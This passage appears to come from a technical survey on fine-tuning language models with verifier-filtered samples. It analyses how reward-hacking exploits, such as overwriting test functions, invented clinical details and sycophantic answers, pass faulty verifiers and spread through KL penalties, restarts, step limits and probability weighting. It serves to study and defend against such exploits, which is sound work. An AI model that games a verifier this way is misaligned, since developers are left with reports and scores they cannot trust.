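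Suppose the base model writes an output with a reward above 1,000 once in a million attempts, and one with a reward above 100,000 once in ten billion. Raising the first kind to 1 percent of all outputs adds at least about 10 to the average reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.08. Raising the second kind to 0.01 percent adds just as much, for a divergence of only about 0.001. With still more extreme outputs, the divergence needed for the same gain falls towards zero, so the penalty can't prevent this shift at any value of β.

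This cannot happen with a verifier that returns 0 or 1. An exploit gets a reward of 1 however extreme it is, so making it 1 percent of outputs adds at most 0.01 to the average reward. Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. The objection does apply when the reward has no practical ceiling, as might happen if programs were rewarded for speed. It then applies to filtering too, because Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for keeping only outputs above a reward threshold. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, the average true value of the kept outputs falls back to the base model's average as the threshold rises.

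They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They searched for token sequences that one of these models scored too highly, but found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.03, at a divergence of more than 13.

A bounded reward rules out the catastrophe but not ordinary exploits. The paper shows that a penalized model can become very useful when the error is light-tailed, but this result assumes that the error is independent of true value. On an unsolved prompt they are not independent, because the only outputs that pass are worthless. The model's protection there depends on how large β is relative to the rarity of the exploit.

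### Restarting from the base weights

ReST-EM and STaR fine-tune the original model in every round, whereas the earlier ReST continues from the latest model. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a PaLM 2 model trained on the APPS programming problems. Scores on APPS were similar, but the restarted model did substantially better on HumanEval, which it was not trained on. Restarting therefore seems to protect general ability, as they intended, with little loss on the training task.

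*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* returns to the clean pre-training checkpoint for a similar reason. Its reinforcement-learning stage produced a model that reasoned well, but the model's outputs had become narrow, and the training runs mixed correct and spurious reasoning. To keep the new model from inheriting the narrowness, the paper uses the old model only to write samples. It also adds examples that give an answer without reasoning.

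Restarting from the base model does not remove exploits from the training data. In the running example with 64 samples per prompt, the first round leaves about 6 unsolved prompts that the model always answers with the exploit. In the second round, it writes 64 exploits for each of these prompts, and all 64 pass the filter. The developer then restores the base model, which produces the exploit with probability 1 in 1,000, and fine-tunes it on a file in which the exploit is the only answer to those prompts. The exploit rate on those prompts returns to 100 percent. Exploits also grow from 0.22 percent to about 0.9 percent of the retained set. If the model fits the data exactly, restarting makes no difference, because the result depends only on the file.

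The Tencent pipeline is more exposed to the same risk. If the reinforcement-learning stage had made an exploit common, many of the samples would contain it, and the clean checkpoint would learn it from them. The filter, which includes a critic model, is the only safeguard against this.

Restarting from the base model becomes useful once someone has found the exploit. The developer can repair the verifier, rerun it on the old samples and then restart, which produces a model that has never trained on the exploit. Without the restart, the weights would still carry the effects of training on the exploit in earlier rounds.

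### Limits on the size of each step

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) borrows a step limit from PPO. For each token in the training data, the method computes the ratio of the current model's probability to that of a slightly older copy. Once the ratio passes 1.28, the token stops contributing to the update. Until then, each token, rare or common, contributes about as strongly as it would in ordinary fine-tuning.

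One experiment kept the older copy fixed, which makes it a true anchor to the starting model. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on long mathematical solutions.

| Training | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | 73.9% |
| Step limit, fixed copy | 13.0% | 76.5% |
| Step limit, copy renewed every 4 steps | 22.5% | 72.1% |
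| Ordinary fine-tuning | 22.1% | 54.4% |

The fixed copy would be a strong defence against some exploits. If a whole exploit depended on one token with a probability of 0.1 percent, training could raise that probability only to about 0.13 percent. But with it the model also learned little mathematics. Renewing the copy solved that problem and still preserved the ability to follow instructions, so developers would use this version. It doesn't limit how far the model can move in total, because each renewal allows a token's probability to rise by another 28 percent. Twenty-eight renewals are enough to multiply the probability by 1,000, and 56 by a million. In the main experiment on this model, the copy was renewed every 8 steps over a run of 1,300 steps.

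A KL penalty has the same weakness if the developer replaces the base model with the latest model after every round, because the factors of exp(1/β) multiply across rounds. Five rounds at β = 0.5 have the same optimum as one round at β = 0.1, and the exploit reaches 96 percent instead of stopping at 0.7 percent.

*Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) uses a moving anchor. The method first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way, then trains the model towards that copy through a series of intermediate targets. If the copy has learned an exploit, the model still learns it, but more gradually. Suppose each target averages the two models' probabilities, giving the copy a weight of one tenth, and the copy always uses the exploit. The model's exploit rate then rises to just over 10 percent after one step, whether it started at one in 1,000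 or one in a million, and to 88 percent after twenty.

Small adapters and few epochs do not reliably prevent a model from learning exploits. The two Countdown-Code models with the highest exploit rates had been fine-tuned with only LoRA adapters, and GPT-4o mini learned to exploit after five epochs on 19 samples.

Very short training keeps a rare exploit rare for a while. In the two-answer model behind the growth times, 3 units of fine-tuning multiply any small probability by about 20, so an exploit at 0.1 percent rises to about 2 percent and one at 0.0001 percent rises to 0.002 percent. Another 3 units in the next round would take the more common exploit to 23 percent. If training restarted from the base model before that round, the exploit would end the round at about 2 percent again, so short training and restarts work better together than either does alone. But correct answers that start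 at 50 percent reach only 75 percent in 3 units, and with a restart before every round they would never get higher.

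## Weighting samples by how probable they were

A developer can also restore the missing factor directly by giving less weight to rarer kept samples. The weight can be based on how often a prompt's samples passed the verifier or on the probability the model assigned to the text. The choice between these makes a large difference to exploits.

### Weighting prompts by acceptance rate

*Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) gives a short derivation of the first kind of weight. Suppose N₊ of a prompt's N samples pass. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then estimates the gradient as

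(N₊/N) · (the average of ∇log π(y) over the N₊ accepted samples).

The average gradient over a prompt's accepted samples is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient. Multiplying the prompt's average loss by its acceptance rate, N₊/N, therefore turns the first step of fine-tuning into a policy-gradient step.

In the running example with a quota of four successes per prompt, exploits make up 10.2 percent of the retained set. If the developer weights each prompt by its acceptance rate, 0.501 for solvable prompts and 0.001 for unsolved ones, exploits carry 0.22 percent of the total weight. This is also their share when the developer keeps every success, so the weighting cancels the quota's effect on the exploits' share.

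To weight samples by their probability, the developer has to record the number of attempts each prompt took. If a prompt took M attempts to reach four successes, 3/(M − 1) estimates its acceptance rate correctly on average. With a quota of one success, the obvious estimate, 1/M, is on average about seven times too high for an unsolved prompt. Even with that error, exploits would carry only about 0.3 percent of the weight.

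The weight also slows training on each unsolved prompt. In the two-answer model used to calculate the growth times, 20 units of ordinary fine-tuning are more than enough for the exploit to take over. With a weight of 0.001, the same training raises the exploit's probability only from 0.1 to 0.102 percent. Estimating the weight from one success in 64 samples gives 0.016, and the probability then rises to about 0.14 percent.

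Some methods weight prompts the other way. In *NFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) estimate each question's acceptance rate r and multiply its loss by √((1 − r)/r) to concentrate on hard questions. A success on a question the model answers correctly once in 64 attempts then counts about eight times as much as a success on one it answers correctly half the time. They train on every question with at least one success and one failure, so a single exploit would be enough to include a question. Their method, which also learns from wrong answers, matched or beat leading reinforcement learning methods on mathematics. Extra weight on hard questions can therefore be worthwhile when the verifier is sound.

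Acceptance rates are a poor guide when another model writes the samples, because they measure that model's behavior. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* shows that fine-tuning on such samples adds a term that weights each accepted output in proportion to the ratio of its probability under the other model to its probability under the trained one. If a teacher writes an exploit in 1.2 percent of its answers and the student would write it in one of 100,000, that ratio is 1,200. Cancelling the ratio would protect the student from the exploit, but would also stop it from learning most of what was new in the teacher's answers.

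### Requiring a minimum number of successes

A simpler rule is to drop every prompt with fewer than two successes in 64 samples. Solvable prompts almost always pass. An unsolved prompt yields at least one exploit 6.2 percent of the time but at least two only 0.19 percent of the time, so the expected number of exploit-only prompts falls from about 6 to 0.2.

The chance of drawing two exploits is roughly proportional to the square of the exploit's probability, so an exploit ten times rarer is about a hundred times less likely to get its prompt into the training set. When prompts are selected, the rule is therefore even stricter than probability weighting. But a prompt that passes is trained on at full weight. In about one run in six, at least one unsolved prompt passes, and if training makes the exploit the usual answer to that prompt, it will pass easily in every later round. The rule also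 doesn't remove the roughly 58 exploits on solvable prompts, where correct programs compete with them.

The minimum should be a rate, not a fixed count. If the developer draws 1,000 samples per prompt and still requires two successes, about 26 of the 100 unsolved prompts will meet the minimum. Requiring the same rate as before, about 31 successes in 1,000, would exclude almost all of them. With unlimited attempts, a fixed count would exclude no prompts, because every prompt would eventually reach it.

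### Weighting each token by its probability

Dynamic Fine-Tuning, the method that Wu and colleagues built on their analysis of the factor 1/π(y), weights text instead of prompts. In its original form, it multiplies the loss for a whole answer by the model's current probability of that answer:

loss = −[π(y)] · log π(y).

The square brackets mean that training treats the weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. The gradient is then −∇π(y), the same as under a policy gradient that rewards only that answer.

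The probability of a whole answer is usually far too small to be a practical weight. Wu and colleagues note that such weights can make training numerically unstable, so they weight each token separately:

loss = −Σ [π(yₜ)] · log π(yₜ),

where π(yₜ) is the probability of token t given the text before it.

This change greatly weakens the push toward an exploit that depends on one improbable token, but it has much less effect when the improbability is spread over many tokens. Suppose that an exploit depends on one token with a probability of 0.001, and that the rest of its text follows almost automatically. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes that token's score up with a strength of almost 1, and Dynamic Fine-Tuning with a strength of about 0.001. An exploit made of ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is about as rare, since 0.5¹⁰ is about 0.001, but Dynamic Fine-Tuning only halves the push on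 each of its tokens.

The next table extends the two-answer model to these cases. Each uncertain token has its own adjustable log-odds, and the exploit is the only training example for its prompt.

| Exploit with a probability of about 0.001 | Time to reach 50%, ordinary fine-tuning | With token weights | With whole-answer weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 0.001 | 8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ten tokens at 0.5 | 16 | 19 | 580 |

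Token weights therefore delay the first exploit more than a hundredfold but barely delay the second. Overwriting a test function could fall into either group, since it might depend on one improbable token or on a series of fairly probable ones.

Whole-answer weights delay both exploits, but they penalize long answers. A correct program of 500 tokens, each with a probability of 0.98, has a total probability of about 0.00004. A short exploit with a probability of 0.001 would get about 24 times its weight, even if half of the model's attempts were correct programs written in different ways. The acceptance rate avoids this problem because it counts all successful answers, however they are written.

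Whole-answer weights also overcorrect at the start when the samples come from the model being trained. An exploit with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about one sample in 1,000, and the weight then multiplies that sample's effect by another 0.001. Wu and colleagues designed the method for expert demonstrations, whose frequency in the data doesn't depend on the model's probabilities.

### Results of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, and a critique

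Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked mathematics problems and averaged their scores on five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 15.66 points over its starting score with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 2.09 with ordinary fine-tuning. The difference was smaller for LLaMA-3.2-3B, which gained 3.46 points with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 2.05 with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning made models worse on some hard problems. For example, it lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, from 6.68 to 2.48 percent, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 8.56 percent.

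Wu and colleagues also tested the method on programming, problems involving images and a form of reinforcement learning from stored samples, but not on exploits. The gains show that giving improbable tokens less weight can help a model learn from good demonstrations, but not how it affects training on answers that passed a faulty verifier.

The size of the gains also depends on the setting. When Gan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and tested it on a partly different set of six benchmarks, the average gain was 21.2 points with Dynamic Fine-Tuning and 18.3 with ordinary fine-tuning. Their method applies the probability weight only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold, so moderately rare tokens keep their full effect. With a threshold below 0.5, this would still damp the exploit that depends on one rare token, but it would not affect the ten-token exploit. Zhu and colleagues,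 who developed the anchored version of Dynamic Fine-Tuning, report that the original is unstable on some tasks.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, raise the more basic objection that probability alone cannot distinguish a token that contains useful new information from one that is an error in the training data, since either can have a low probability. They also point out that the usual token weights are never negative, so they can weaken or strengthen the push towards a token in the training data but cannot turn it into a push away from that token. Deleting a flagged exploit has the same limitation, because it stops the model from being trained towards the exploit but does not penalize it.

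Li and colleagues propose correcting the model after ordinary fine-tuning instead. Their method, SCALE, freezes the changes that fine-tuning made and learns to weaken, reverse or amplify them at each token, in whichever way makes the model's predictions more certain. On three Qwen models, its average mathematics scores were 5.03, 6.08 and 1.91 points higher than Dynamic Fine-Tuning's.

SCALE would be risky with exploits in the training data. Li and colleagues show in a simplified setting that greater certainty strengthens helpful changes only if the model already favours the correct answer. If it favours a wrong one, the effect reverses. A model that has just learned to answer an unsolved prompt with an exploit favours a wrong answer, so SCALE could amplify the exploit.

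### Weighting by the change in probability

*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) derives a weight that suits a model's own samples better. Let ref(y) be the probability of output y under the model that generated the samples. The current model's acceptance rate is the average of v(y) · π(y)/ref(y) over those samples, because the ratio corrects for how the model has changed since sampling.

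Any positive number x is at least 1 + ln x. Replacing the probability ratio x with 1 + ln x gives a lower bound on the acceptance rate, and maximizing this bound is the same as ordinary fine-tuning on accepted samples. The bound is exact at the start but loosens as the model changes. If an output becomes 100 times as probable, the ratio is 100, but 1 + ln 100 is only 5.6.

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting each accepted sample by q(y)/ref(y), where q is a distribution the developer chooses. If q follows the current model, every weight starts at 1, so there is no overcorrection, and the expected update matches policy gradient even after many steps on the same samples. But the closer q stays to the current model, the more the weights vary and the noisier training becomes, so they recommend preventing extreme weights.

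In their experiments, the method scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 64.1 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Zhu and colleagues tested the method in a different setup, limiting the weights to between 0.2 and 1.8, as in the original work. It scored 17.6 percent on AIME 2024, and they report that their own step-limited fine-tuning ultimately performed better.

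Importance weighting restores the probability weighting only on average over many sets of samples. Most sets of 64 samples from an unsolved prompt contain no exploit, which offsets the strong push toward the exploit in the few that do. Once an exploit is in the file, its weight grows as the model learns it. In the two-answer model, an exploit that starts at one in 1,000 reaches 50 percent after about 1 unit of training with unlimited weights, about 4.5 units with a maximum weight of 1.8, and 8 units with ordinary fine-tuning. Importance weighting would therefore worsen lock-in on the prompts that cause it.

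### Using rarity to choose what to label

Envelope sampling also uses a weight that depends on probability, but for a different purpose. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) study the case where a developer can afford a few expert labels to correct a judge model before training against it. If the labelled outputs come from the base model, they seldom include the rare outputs that the judge overrates.

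Envelope sampling starts from a model already optimized against the uncorrected judge. It selects outputs for labelling with probability proportional to s · w(s), where s is the model's probability of producing the output. The weight w falls steadily as s rises, from a maximum set by the developer towards 1, so rare outputs get more labels than their probability alone would give them. Probability weighting works in the opposite direction, but a developer can combine the two by checking rare outputs more often and training on them less strongly.

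Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on a model that writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, so it overrated notes with invented vital signs. A stronger language model stood in for the expert and labelled eight notes. Another model then used the labels to rewrite the judge's instructions.

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs |
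|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% |
| Trained after labelling notes from the base model | 19.8% |
| Trained after labelling notes from envelope sampling | 1.0% |

In a second experiment, a judge rewarded agreement with a user's wrong answer to a trivia question. The base model gave the wrong answer 3.1 percent of the time, and optimization with a KL penalty raised that rate to 37.7 percent. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

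The same idea can help with a pass-or-fail verifier. In the quota version of the running example, the developer could fine-tune a throwaway copy of the model on the unweighted file. If the copy fit the file exactly, about a tenth of its answers would be exploits. An auditor who read 30 of them would have a 96 percent chance of finding an exploit, compared with 3 percent for 30 answers from the base model.

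### How long the weights last

A weight that stays fixed during training can lose its effect. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the differences had mostly disappeared. On a typical test image, 82 percent of the differently weighted models agreed, compared with 78 percent of models that differed only in their random starting point.

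A network that can fit every training example does not have to fit some worse to fit others better, so the weights mainly affect which examples it fits first. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theoretical account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

The same reasoning applies to acceptance-rate weights. If an exploit is the only training example for a prompt, the model minimizes the loss on that prompt by always using the exploit, whether the example's weight is 1 or 0.001. Keeping every success in the file has the same limitation.

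Fortunately, most fine-tuning is short. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases, the most extreme sample weights took more than 100 epochs to lose their effect, but developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Penalizing large network weights preserved some of the effect for longer, but the strength of the effect then depended on the size of the penalty.

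Dropping examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them, which is a reason to prefer a minimum-success rule. A developer could also use acceptance rates to drop prompts at random, keeping each one with a probability proportional to its acceptance rate. In the quota version, if every solvable prompt stays, each unsolved prompt has a one-in-501 chance of staying, so on average about 0.2 of the 100 unsolved prompts remain. As with the minimum-success rule, any prompt that remains gets full weight in training.

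Weights recomputed at every step do not fade in this way, but they rise as an exploit becomes more common. At best they reproduce policy gradient. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, an exploit that started at 0.09 percent took over even under a method that keeps part of the weighting. Sample weights alone only change how quickly an exploit spreads, but a KL penalty can limit how common it is at the end of training.

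### The cost to rare genuine solutions

Probability weighting reduces the influence of a rare correct solution just as much as that of an equally rare exploit. On the 100 hard prompts in the audit example, one attempt in 100 is correct and one in 1,000 is the exploit. With a quota of four successes, these prompts supply 9 percent of the retained set, but acceptance-rate weights reduce their share of the training to 0.24 percent. About 51 of the prompts yield at least one success in 64 samples, but the minimum-success rule keeps only about 16 in the training set.

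The experiments by Kruszewski and colleagues give some idea of what rare solutions are worth. Their method, α-DPG, has a setting, α, that controls the strength of the probability weighting. It draws fresh samples from the current model and, apart from a constant, rewards each accepted output y by

(p(y)/π(y))^(1 − α),

where p(y) is the output's probability in the filtered base distribution. With α close to 1, every accepted output gets nearly the same reward, as in plain policy gradient. With α at 0, the division by π(y) cancels the disadvantage of being rare, and training aims for the same distribution as filtered-sample training.

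Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so a rare accepted output is a genuine solution. The table gives results on 200 test problems. Its second column shows the reward for an accepted output that is 1,000 times rarer in the model's outputs than in the filtered distribution, before they cap the reward at about 10.

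| Training | Reward for the rare output | Average success per attempt | Problems solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| α = 0 | 1,000 | 61.8% | 88.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 178 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.5 | 32 | 62.8% | 86.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 2 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 1 | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | – | 70.0% | 81.0% |

Raising α from 0.25 to 0.999 increased the average success rate by almost 10 points, but the model solved 14 fewer of the 200 problems within 256 attempts. It also solved 10 fewer than before training. Many of the problems it lost were problems the original model had solved in under a fifth of its attempts. With α at 0.25, the model lost only three problems.

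The loss matters most to developers who can make many attempts and check each one, as in theorem proving. Someone who needs a single good answer would prefer the higher average success rate. The experiment covers one task and one model, but it shows that probability weighting can discard valuable solutions when the verifier is reliable.

When the verifier is less reliable, a developer can recover some of these solutions by auditing prompts with low acceptance rates before discarding them. In the earlier example with 100 hard prompts, the auditor had about 66 programs to read, and about 54 of them were correct. The developer could return those 54 to the training set at full weight and leave out the 12 exploits.
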